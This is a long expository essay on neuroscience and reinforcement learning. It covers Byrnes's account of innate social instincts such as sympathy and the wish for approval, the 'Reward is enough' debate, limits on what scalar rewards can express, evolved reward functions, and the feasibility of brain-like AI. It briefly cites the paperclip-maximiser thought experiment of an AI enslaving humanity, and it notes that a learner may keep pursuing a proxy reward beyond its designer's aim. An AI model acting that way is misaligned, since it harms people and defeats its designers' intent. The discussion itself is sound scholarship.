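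The Thought Assessor also needs to learn from the right thoughts. If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, their brain might link the singer with the alarm. Byrnes thinks that the brainstem prevents this by forcing their attention onto the spider, and that the relevant Thought Assessor learns only while they are paying attention to what they see.

He uses the same two mechanisms, attention and control over when learning happens, to explain how an innate circuit could respond to another person's feelings. Suppose Zoe walks in looking tense. Her face switches on the conspecific signal, which draws the observer's attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from the observer's own body. The part of the cortex that models bodily feelings normally has to match signals from the body. During this gap, it can model whatever feeling best fits the rest of the thought,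 which is tension because the thought is about Zoe.

When an observer notices that another person is tense, a Thought Assessor that predicts tension responds. It learned to predict tension from the observer's own experience, because it receives corrections only when she is paying attention to her own body. The Steering Subsystem therefore receives a prediction of tension along with a signal that another person is present. An innate rule can treat this combination as a sign that the other person is tense.

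The mechanism works only for feelings. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the observer's cortex can represent that fact, but the Steering Subsystem has no signal for saxophones. It has signals for pain, pleasure and physiological arousal (the body's state of alertness). Byrnes concludes that social instincts can't respond directly to what other people see or think, and he believes this matches everyday experience.

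He then describes a "compassion / spite circuit", which produces a reward from another person's apparent pleasure. The reward depends on whether the observer regards that person as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake, which Byrnes thinks the observer's own arousal tracks. He gives no equation, but a simple version would be:

r = f × a × p

Here p is the other person's apparent pleasure, from −1 to 1, f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and a is the observer's arousal, from 0 to 1. Suppose a woman feels equally friendly towards her neighbour and her boss (f = 0.5), and both seem equally pleased (p = 0.8). If a is 0.25 for the neighbour and 1 for the boss, the neighbour's pleasure gives her a reward of 0.1 and the boss's gives her 0.4. If she came to see the boss as an enemy (f = −0.5), the same pleasure would give her −0.4, and equal displeasure (p = −0.8)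 would give her 0.4.

Byrnes expects several other circuits to influence f. One might make a person seem more like a friend when good things happen in that person's company, even if the good thing is only food. Byrnes hasn't worked out the others.

### The wish for approval

The six-year-old who tidies her room to get mangoes from her grandmother may also want her grandmother to think well of her. Byrnes argues that the same circuit can produce this wish without a separate drive for approval.

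Suppose the grandmother sees the tidy room, turns to the girl and smiles. Byrnes thinks the girl's brainstem detects the eye contact, which raises her arousal. She sees that her grandmother is pleased, and because she regards her grandmother as a friend, the circuit produces a large reward. Credit assignment then makes whatever she is thinking about more attractive, including the tidy room and her grandmother's pleasure.

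The circuit responds most strongly during eye contact, when the grandmother is nearly always thinking about the girl. The best predictor of a large reward is therefore her grandmother being pleased with her, so the girl learns to want that. The same applies when someone calls her name or turns to face her. If the circuit responded equally whenever her grandmother was happy, the girl would mainly learn to want her grandmother to be happy.

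In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the rewards from this circuit into four kinds:

| | The other person is not thinking about the girl | The other person is thinking about the girl |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants her friend to be happy | Approval: she wants her friend to like her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants her enemy to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

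This explains Marblestone's shame without assuming that the brain has an innate concept of a scientist. When the colleague he admires raises his arousal, looks at him and seems displeased, his brain produces a strongly negative reward.

The girl can also get a reward by imagining her grandmother's smile. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why evolution might allow this. If the brain produced a negative reward only when a spider was visible, a person would learn to feel better by closing her eyes. Thought Assessors prevent this by causing real negative rewards when she merely believes the spider is nearby. Similarly, good news about a distant friend can be rewarding.

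Imagined approval is less rewarding than actual approval but is always available. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that some people seek it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and suggests that people sometimes call this pride. Imagined approval can also lead them to follow a norm when nobody is watching. The norms vary widely. Thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, so the same circuit might make one teenager proud of baggy jeans and another proud of being well-read.

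In a comment on the post, a reader objected that a wish for approval might explain why people obey a norm, but not why anyone first punished someone else for breaking it, since people have no reason to expect approval for punishing others until they have seen it happen. Byrnes replied that anger can begin without any norm, for example when one sister wants pizza for dinner and the other pushes for sushi. People then learn that anger reveals what someone cares about, so a person can later show support for honesty by getting angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how the brain comes to treat the sister as an enemy.

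If sympathy makes a friend's suffering produce a negative reward, a person can stop that negative reward by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the friend is fine, or ceasing to see him as a person. Byrnes thinks the harder question is why people don't always look away, and suggests it is partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion. Fiske (2009) reviews related brain-imaging research in *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization*, and writes that people categorise someone as human, with a mind, before they judge how warm and competent he is. That is compatible with Byrnes's conspecific signal, but it doesn't show that a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem produces the categorisation.

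Byrnes is much less confident about these instincts than about the innate detectors and learned predictors. He calls his examples speculative and "oversimplified at best", and the May 2026 version of his account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is still a preprint. He used to think that people wanted approval from those they admired, but now thinks they want it from those with whom an interaction feels important. His evidence includes his nine-year-old, who longs to impress his parents but cared very little about a four-year-old's admiration. Many theories could explain that example. A better test would be his prediction that people with low arousal are more interested in status, relative to compassion, than other people are, but he hasn't checked it.

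### What animals show

Researchers have found several circuits for social behaviour in the hypothalamus. Marblestone describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified hypothalamic circuits involved in a mouse's response to isolation. Being alone produces an unpleasant state like loneliness, which makes the mouse seek company and interact more when reunited with others. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of hypothalamic neurons that combine an animal's internal drive with social contact to control whether it mates.

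These experiments support the claim that the Steering Subsystem contains specific social drives. They are weaker evidence for Byrnes's solution to the grounding problem, because a mouse could detect company by smell and touch. Neither drive requires a learned idea of a particular companion or its feelings.

Songbirds offer a closer parallel. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song, then practises it thousands of times. Dopamine neurons signal whether each note is closer to the tutor's song or further from it. The genome could not contain one particular tutor's song, so the dopamine signal must depend on something the bird has learned. In Marblestone's interpretation, something like a Thought Assessor makes the comparison.

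The signal also depends on the bird's company. When a bird practises alone, error signals sharply correct its song, but when it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress those signals and the song stays as it is. But the bird may store its memory of the song in a predictable part of the brain, where an innate circuit could find it. The genome would then need to specify the location but not the song, which is easier than finding the idea of a friend among everything the cortex has learned.

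Some animals also seem to help one another flexibly. Byrnes cites a 2015 experiment in which rats chose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helped another rat, and a 2014 experiment in which rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. He acknowledges that a simpler mechanism could explain this. For instance, rats might squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and other rats might find the sound itself rewarding.

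The evidence on laughter is less settled than Marblestone suggests. In Byrnes's account, the hypothalamus or brainstem makes an animal laugh when it detects slight danger together with stronger evidence of safety, as in tickling. Marblestone writes that researchers have found these circuits in tickled rats, but in *A Theory of Laughter* Byrnes says he thinks nobody has studied the relevant group of neurons yet. One reader of the piece also doubted that the theory explains jokes, because when he makes one he looks for a clash between two interpretations, not a mixture of danger and safety.

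The 2023 mouse cell atlas by Fei Chen and colleagues shows a large number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which fits the idea that these regions contain many innate circuits. But the regions also control breathing, sleep and body temperature, so we can't tell from this number how many of the cell types are for social behaviour.

For people, the most important evidence is missing. As far as Byrnes knows, no one has found, in any species, the neurons that would classify others as friends or enemies. He suggests looking for the conspecific signal by finding an innate face detector and studying each group of neurons it connects to. That is feasible in animals, but researchers can't trace and switch off small groups of neurons in healthy people, and ordinary brain scans are too coarse to separate them. Byrnes also offers no experiment showing that people briefly stop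 attending to their own bodies when they meet someone's eye. He thinks such short gaps are too hard to notice, so introspection wouldn't settle the question. A complete wiring diagram would help, and he expects one for the mouse within years.

### Could ordinary learning be enough?

Beren Millidge, an AI and neuroscience researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism. An animal learns from its own experience which situations are good or bad. When it sees another animal in a similar situation, this learning carries over, so it responds as if it were in that situation itself. On this view, evolution did not have to create empathy for its social benefits.

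Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to respond differently to similar things. Someone can love feta and dislike tofu, although both are white and come in blocks. Suppose a boy who has stubbed his toe gives the sight of his brother stubbing a toe a value of −0.8. He feels no pain when his brother does this, so the reward is 0. Under the learning rule for dopamine, with a learning rate of 0.5, the value shrinks to −0.4 after one event and to −0.025 after five. To defend ordinary learning, Millidge would have to explain why this doesn't happen to empathy. Byrnes avoids the problem by proposing that the Thought Assessor stops learning while the boy is attending to his brother.

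A psychology experiment provides some support for the view that concern for others comes from ordinary learning. USC Dornsife reports that people came to care more about someone whose happiness they had learned to associate with rewards for themselves. The effect was subtle but continued after the rewards stopped. Millidge's view could explain how this concern began, but so could Byrnes's, since he thinks good experiences with someone can make that person seem more like a friend. The participants had also lived among other people all their lives, so the result can't show whether someone without innate social rewards would have learned the same concern.

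Concern for others need not be selfish even if it begins with a reward in one's own brain, because a reward is not the same as the want it trains. The girl's brain may reward her when her friend cheers up, but what she wants can still be her friend's happiness. If she wanted only to end her own discomfort, she would be equally content to leave the room. La Rochefoucauld called even disinterested love a kind of bargain, but Batson (2009) argues in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* that feeling compassion for someone in need can make that person's welfare an ultimate goal, which is compatible with Byrnes's account.

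### Culture and reason

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes rejects the standard view that people inherit mental and motivational machinery specialised for handling social rules. She proposes a cultural account of how people comply with norms, enforce them and comment on them. Byrnes agrees that culture supplies many of the rules, and his circuit isn't specialised for rules. They disagree about motivation. A purely cultural account has to explain why a young child would care about approval before anyone had taught her to.

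It also has to explain similarities between cultures. In research reported by UC Santa Barbara, people in different countries gave very similar relative values to qualities such as trustworthiness, attractiveness and generosity. Tooby, one of the researchers, concludes that a common human nature underlies these judgements. In Estrada's account of a follow-up study, lead author Daniel Sznycer describes pride as an internal reward for acts that make others value a person. But people everywhere have practical reasons to prefer trustworthy and generous neighbours, so they could learn similar values separately.

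Comparisons between cultures can also show that a trait that seems innate depends on upbringing. A reader of *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* pointed to a 1966 study of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, whereas San foragers in the Kalahari were unaffected. If culture can influence how long a line looks, similar answers from a few countries are not enough to show that a social value is innate.

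Other philosophers base morality on reason. Churchland (2017), in *The Impact of Social Neuroscience on Moral Philosophy*, contrasts Kant, who tested a proposed rule by asking whether a rational person could make it universal, with Darwin, who attributed conscience to social instincts, habits and reason together. A Kantian can treat the test as an account of what people ought to do, which doesn't compete with neuroscience. If the test is meant to explain what motivates people, it would have to explain why they care more about a friend in front of them than about an equally unhappy stranger, and why some people who reason well lack social feeling.

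Byrnes thinks that people endorse a moral principle partly because the thought of it appeals to them, and that sympathy and approval are probably the main sources of that appeal. But instincts that respond most strongly to friends, faces and eye contact don't by themselves explain a principle such as preventing the suffering of all sentient beings. To reach that principle, a person also has to recognize through reasoning that strangers suffer in the same way as friends.

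## The claim that maximising reward is enough for general intelligence

In Byrnes's account, children care about approval because of very specific rules in the human reward function. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that intelligence doesn't depend on such specifics. They think a great many different rewards would produce it if the world is complex enough and the learner is good enough. If they are right, this supports premise 4 of Byrnes's argument.

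### A hypothesis and a conjecture

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton make two separate claims. The first, their reward-is-enough hypothesis, is about why intelligence and its associated abilities exist. It says they can be understood "as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its ...", that is, as means to maximising reward. The second is a conjecture about how to build a system with these abilities. It says that a powerful reinforcement learner in a complex environment would in practice become generally intelligent through trial and error.

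The main example in "Reward is Enough" is a squirrel whose brain maximises only relief from hunger. To find enough food in a real forest, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them in wind and snow, choose where to bury them, remember those places, and mislead other squirrels about them. It therefore needs perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence. It doesn't need a separate reward for remembering, because it would go hungry if it forgot where its nuts were.

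"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero as its example from AI. AlphaZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind, where all four authors worked. Earlier researchers had studied the openings, shapes, tactics and endgames of Go as separate problems, and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of each game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It became good at all these parts of the game together, and it also learned chess by the same method.

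The squirrel would still need to perceive, plan and remember if it were instead maximising its survival time or minimising its pain. "Reward is enough" gives the extreme example of an agent that gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery or set up a pebble company.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, find this example alarming. It reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They also complain that *Reward is enough* calls for developing AGI without suggesting a reward that would make it safe, a subject that Silver and Sutton took up in 2025.

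### Is the hypothesis true by definition?

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objects that the hypothesis is circular. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measures that ability by reward, so whatever is good at getting reward is intelligent, but this explains nothing. Roitblat compares it to Molière's joke about a student who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

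Sutton partly agrees. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), he said that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

The hypothesis has some content beyond the definition, because it includes a prediction that could turn out to be false. Silver and colleagues expect an agent rewarded only for food to develop language if talking helps it to eat. They say this is much stronger than the claim that a programmer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for example by rewarding each grammatical sentence.

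The claim that maximising reward is enough for general intelligence is hard to test on animals. Squirrels and people both get hungry, and they have lived in the same woods for a long time, but only people talk. Defenders of the claim could reply that a squirrel's brain is too small for language, or that a squirrel can eat well without it. Both replies are reasonable, but one or the other could explain why almost any animal lacks almost any ability.

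Lecture slides from McGill University, also called *Reward is Enough*, describe the paper as a thought experiment about whether AI researchers could treat the pursuit of reward as their one overarching problem. The slides suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title. Sutton similarly told his interviewer that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. On this reading, the hypothesis is a reasonable guide to research, but the case for AGI rests on the conjecture.

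### What the learner starts with

Roitblat also argues that reward gets the credit for work human designers did. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way to represent the board, a procedure for searching possible moves, and a network that could only output probabilities for those moves. AlphaZero didn't have to discover that it was playing a game, or that players take turns. He sees the same mistake in B. F. Skinner's experiments on animal learning. Skinner's rats learned to press levers for food, but rats tend to touch levers anyway, and pigeons will peck at a lit disc in a dark box without reward.

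Roitblat concludes from this that rewards select among available alternatives but can't create new ones. For example, a mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be.

Roitblat is right about the starting point, but his conclusion is too strong. A learner can create alternatives by combining simple actions in new ways. AlphaZero's designers supplied the legal moves but not the strategies, and it found opening sequences that were new to experts. Whether a learner could also invent its own way of representing a problem is a harder question. Roitblat considers this ability essential to general intelligence, and AlphaZero did not need it.

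*Reward is enough* accepts that some knowledge has to come from evolution or, in a machine, from the designer. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. According to the paper, the balance should shift towards learned knowledge in richer environments and longer lives. The hypothesis can therefore accommodate a great deal of built-in structure. The conjecture is more exposed to Roitblat's objection, because if intelligence depends mostly on built-in structure, engineers can't count on reward to supply that structure.

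### Tasks that one number cannot express

Sutton had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks cannot be expressed as maximising a reward that depends only on the agent's present situation and action.

One of their counterexamples has two situations and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one situation. Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, and either sweeps or mops each time it enters a room. Its owner wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which is which. She gives it a reward of *a* for sweeping the kitchen, *b* for mopping the kitchen, *c* for sweeping the hall and *d* for mopping the hall.

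| What the robot always does | Wanted? | Reward for one visit to each room |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps the kitchen, mops the hall | Yes | a + d |
| Mops the kitchen, sweeps the hall | Yes | b + c |
| Sweeps both | No | a + c |
| Mops both | No | b + d |

The rewards for the two wanted habits add up to a + b + c + d, the same total as for the two unwanted ones, so no choice of numbers can make both wanted habits better than both unwanted ones. If she makes the wanted habits equally good and at least as good as anything else, all four tie. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only multiplies the hall's rewards by γ.

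The problem disappears if the robot can remember what it did in the last room, because the owner can then give it a reward of 1 whenever it does something different. The proof therefore shows a limit on rewards that ignore the past, and a designer can often get around that limit by counting the relevant past as part of the present situation.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or determines that none exists. When they tried it on random tasks in small environments, in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where a robot will work may therefore be unable to write its reward function.

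Singh and Precup co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*, and the two are compatible. Sutton's older hypothesis requires a reward for every goal, whereas *Reward is enough* requires only that pursuing some simple reward would call for all the abilities of intelligence. The sweeping and mopping task is a counterexample to the older hypothesis, but it doesn't show that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would lack intelligence.

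### When one number is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when a single reward number can express a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or gambles over them, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

1. Completeness: given any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
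2. Transitivity: her preferences don't go round in a circle.
3. Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
4. Continuity: if she likes apples best and chocolate least, some gamble between apples and chocolate is exactly as good to her as a banana.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: an event can add a fixed amount to the value of what comes after it and can shrink that value, but can't reverse her preferences about what comes after it.

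The fifth condition comes from the way rewards add up. If u is the value of a history, then

u(event, then history) = r(event) + γ(event) × u(history)

where γ is between 0 and 1 and may differ from one event to another. The robot's owner breaks this condition. Once the robot has swept the kitchen she wants it to mop the hall, but once it has mopped the kitchen she wants it to sweep the hall.

Goals that include a limit can break the third condition. Suppose a company wants its driverless taxis to be as fast as possible while causing at most one accident per million trips on average. A fast route takes 20 minutes and causes two accidents per million trips, so the company prefers an ordinary route that takes 30 minutes and causes none. Now suppose roadworks force half the taxis, at random, onto a 40-minute route that causes no accidents. If the other half take the fast route, the average is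 30 minutes with one accident per million trips, which is within the limit. If they take the ordinary route, the average is 35 minutes. The company now prefers the fast route, although neither route has changed. If the reward instead fell by a fixed amount for each accident and each minute, the same route would be better in both cases.

One can conclude from this either that the reward hypothesis is false or that the company's goal is irrational, and the theorem doesn't settle which. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) focus on what designers give up by accepting the conditions. Completeness, for example, rules out the view that happiness and justice can't be compared. They recommend that researchers keep using rewards but stay open to other ways of describing goals.

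### Several rewards instead of one

Vamplew and colleagues want AI systems to receive several rewards and keep them separate. Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but maximising a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose one plan scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan always gets 4 and at least one of the others gets 5 or more, so the third plan never ranks first. Someone who judged each plan by its worse score would choose it.

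A designer could still produce one number by scoring each finished plan on whichever criterion it does worse on. But some goals can't be reduced to one number. If someone won't accept even the slightest extra risk for any gain in speed, no finite weight on risk can represent her preferences, and they violate the continuity condition.

Separate rewards also make an agent more adaptable. An agent that has tracked food and water separately can change its behaviour as soon as water becomes more important, whereas one that has seen only their total has to learn again. The rats that ran to the salt lever when they first lacked salt had this flexibility.

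*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward numbers can always pick out a chosen set of fixed habits, including sets like the robot owner's. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra power comes from giving up at least one of their five conditions. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce learning and imitation. Their case against a single reward is stronger for social intelligence, where an agent may want to persuade someone today without losing his trust. But they don't prove that an agent with one reward couldn't learn to make that trade-off, and a broken friendship would reduce that agent's later rewards too.

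### How long trial and error would take

Even if earning a reward requires intelligence, a learner may never find the behaviour that earns it. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after performing 20 actions in the right order, with ten choices at each step. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and at a billion attempts per second, trying them all would take about 3,000 years. AlphaZero also got its reward only at the end of each game, but it played against itself, so even as a beginner it had an opponent it could beat.

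Silver and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee how much experience an agent would need. But they argue that it can use more than the reward itself. A value function can give it feedback long before the reward arrives, a world model lets it plan, and it can watch how others solve the same problem.

This makes the conjecture more plausible but less distinctive. An agent that learned mostly by prediction and used reward only to choose its actions would still count as maximising reward. "Reward is enough" denies that prediction alone could be enough. It also questions whether copying existing data could be enough, since a million recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

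Large language models have since shown how much an AI can learn from existing human data before reward plays any part. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which leaves open what else a learner may use, but it isn't evidence that an AI could learn as much by trial and error from the start. According to the McGill slides, most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough", and efficient learning is a challenge for the field.

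### Why the brain is awkward evidence for both sides

People are the best evidence that general intelligence is possible, and reward helps train the brain. But predictive learning and dopamine signals unrelated to reward also help train it.

Vamplew and colleagues use animal motivation as evidence against a single reward. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but no animal's brain calculates that. Animals have separate drives for things such as food, water and company, which matter on different timescales. Pain needs attention immediately, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Some regions at the front of the brain do seem to compare different goods on a common scale, but their relative values change as the animal becomes hungry or thirsty.

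A brain with many drives could still have a single reward, since both Keramati and Gutkin's formula and Byrnes's Steering Subsystem combine many inputs into one number. Vamplew and colleagues reply that even such a signal would be hard-coded to serve several objectives. Recordings of different dopamine neurons signalling different errors are better evidence for their view, because they show that the brain uses several teaching signals.

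Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that the brain has all this machinery because it helped animals to reproduce. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward, which evolution has maximised. They suggest that evolution explains the brain a baby starts with, and that trial-and-error learning from an internal reward helps to explain the adult's abilities. This answer makes the hypothesis compatible with the neuroscience, but it also makes the neuroscience poor evidence for the hypothesis. It also weakens the analogy behind the conjecture, because it counts hundreds of millions of years of evolution as part of the learning that produced human intelligence.

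### Where reward functions come from

If evolution's "reward" is reproductive success, it is puzzling that animals find sweetness rewarding instead. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, offer a general explanation by separating the reward function from the fitness function, which measures how well an agent's life went from the point of view of evolution or a designer. The best reward function is the one whose learners end up with the highest fitness:

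r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is the history of an agent that spends its life learning from the reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The average is taken over the environments the agent might face.

In one of their simulations, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up whenever it is not hungry, and thirst has no direct effect on fitness. But the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its thirst keeps coming back.

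The obvious reward function would copy the fitness function and ignore thirst. The agent would then get no reward until it happened to drink, cross the grid before it was thirsty again, and eat. If thirst had a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step and the food was ten steps away, even an agent that went straight there would arrive in time on only about 35 per cent of trips (0.9¹⁰). Singh and colleagues searched through many reward functions and found that the best ones also took thirst into account. These gave a hungry agent less reward when it was thirsty, so it could learn to drink first, and then had a much better chance of learning to eat.

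An ideal planner with unlimited time and perfect knowledge of the grid would not need the extra reward, since it could work out from the fitness function alone that it had to drink. The best reward differs from the real aim because actual learners have limited experience and ability. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* reports further experiments in which an automatic search found rewards that taught agents better than the obvious one. It identifies three situations in which such a search might be particularly useful, and animals face all of them: agents may encounter many different environments, the environment changes, or agents' lives are short.

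Researchers can also let reward functions evolve without scoring each agent. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), each simulated agent inherits a slightly mutated copy of its parent's reward function and learns from it during its life. Agents die of hunger or old age, so a reward function spreads only if agents with it survive and reproduce.

*Reward is enough* acknowledges in a footnote that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designer's goal and still serve it. This qualifies the idea that the choice of reward hardly matters. A perfect learner might become intelligent by collecting pebbles, but for a learner with limited time, the choice of reward could determine whether it learns anything useful. Choosing a reward because it helps the agent learn also carries a risk. The agent on the grid learns to seek water because its designer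 wants it to eat, and it might keep seeking water even where it could eat without drinking.

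## Whether brain-like learning can be built and scaled

Byrnes points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that an AI that learned and reasoned by the same principles as people could, by definition, do everything people can do. Engineers would still have to work out how to write the program and whether they could afford to run it. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a conversation with Patel, Marblestone divides what they would need into the architecture of the network, the learning rule that adjusts its connections, and the training signals that determine what it improves.

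### Architecture and training signals

Neuroscientists know most about the brain's architecture. They have mapped the layers of the cortex, its areas and many of the routes between them, but are much less sure what this arrangement computes. Marblestone raises the possibility that any area of cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part. For example, a person can picture a dog after hearing a bark, or imagine the bark after seeing a dog. An LLM's basic operation runs in only one direction, from the text so far to the next word, though it can learn to do other things on top of that.

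The right architecture might also reduce the need for training. Marblestone describes a new project to build vision systems that assume from the start that surfaces enclose objects and that near objects hide far ones. The project grew out of the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's work.

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have neglected training signals. They like simple measures of error, such as how badly a model predicted the next word, but he suspects that the brain uses different signals in different parts and at different stages of development. Researchers have found some likely examples, including several kinds of dopamine signal, but nobody has a complete list. Engineers could leave out some signals, such as hunger, that an AI has no use for, but they would need others. Byrnes points out that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, would act at random forever if its reward were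 always 0.

### Whether the brain uses backpropagation

Almost all artificial neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. In the smallest possible example, a signal x passes through two connections with weights w₁ and w₂, so the output is y = w₂w₁x. If the right answer is t and the error is E = ½(y − t)², the effect of the first weight on the error is:

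dE/dw₁ = (y − t) × w₂ × x

Suppose x is 1, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 2 and t is 3. The output is 1, and the formula gives (1 − 3) × 2 × 1 = −4. The minus sign means that raising w₁ would reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the output moves from 1 to 1.8.

A computer can simply look up w₂. In a brain, information about the strength of the later synapse would have to travel back to the first one, and nerve fibres normally carry signals only one way. Francis Crick raised objections of this kind in 1989. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found a partial answer in 2016. They sent the error back through fixed random connections, and the forward connections gradually changed until the random feedback became useful. This worked on simple problems such as recognising handwritten digits. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and several like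 it did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

A more recent experiment suggests that the cortex can at least send different teaching signals to different neurons. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues trained mice to turn a pattern on a screen by raising the activity of a few chosen neurons and lowering that of a few others. Signals in the neurons' outermost branches seemed to carry information about errors and reward, and whether they were positive or negative depended on which group a neuron belonged to. A single burst of dopamine couldn't send opposite signals to neighbouring cells. The result fits backpropagation, but also other rules that give each neuron its own error.

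Marblestone says that nobody knows whether the cortex approximates backpropagation, or what errors it would be correcting if it did. He thinks it might use a crude version that works across only a few layers. This uncertainty matters for AI only if the brain's rule is better than backpropagation, which engineers already have, and in some respects it may be. In simulations by Yuhang Song and colleagues (2024), networks that first settled on the activity they should have had, and then changed their connections, learned more efficiently than backpropagation in several situations that animals face.

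### Computing power and data

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives its estimates in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to match the brain. After comparing this with estimates from other methods, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10²¹.

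One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person's first 30 years last about 10⁹ seconds, so training for that long at 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times as many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The same training would take 10²⁶ operations at 10¹⁷ a second, which the richest companies can afford, and 10³⁰ at 10²¹ a second, which nobody can. Hardware is therefore probably not the main obstacle, provided engineers can write software as efficient as the brain's, which Carlsmith warned might be very hard.

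The brain is far more energy-efficient than current AI hardware. It uses roughly 20 watts, according to UMass Amherst, whereas one H100 GPU can draw 700.

The brain also learns language from far fewer words than a language model does. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of data, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text averaging around three-quarters of an English word), which is more than 100,000 times as many words.

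LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a critic of LLMs, argues that this comparison leaves out what children see. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through her eyes, or 115 terabytes in total. Llama 3's training text came to only 60 terabytes, at four bytes per token. But children born blind also learn to talk fluently, so visual data can't fully explain how children learn language from so few words. A better learning rule, evolved teaching signals, or useful structure in the newborn cortex could explain the rest. Engineers might also need less data than current practice suggests. In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, the winning models beat some models trained on trillions of words, although the tests largely covered grammar and the winners couldn't do most of what a chatbot does.

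### Learning without a training phase

Children keep learning while they use what they know, whereas developers usually train an LLM, fix its weights, and then release it. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", because all learning is continual.

Ordinary networks have two problems when they learn this way. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning. A network that has learned Spanish and is then trained only on French changes many of the connections it uses for Spanish, and may lose its Spanish. The other is loss of plasticity, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new.

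Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) measured the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network to tell apart two kinds of ImageNet picture, such as cats and houses, then replaced the pair with a new one, thousands of times. The network reached 89 per cent accuracy on an early pair but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model, although the later pairs were no harder. Over time, many of the network's units stopped responding to anything, others came to duplicate each other, and the weights grew large, which made them slow to change.

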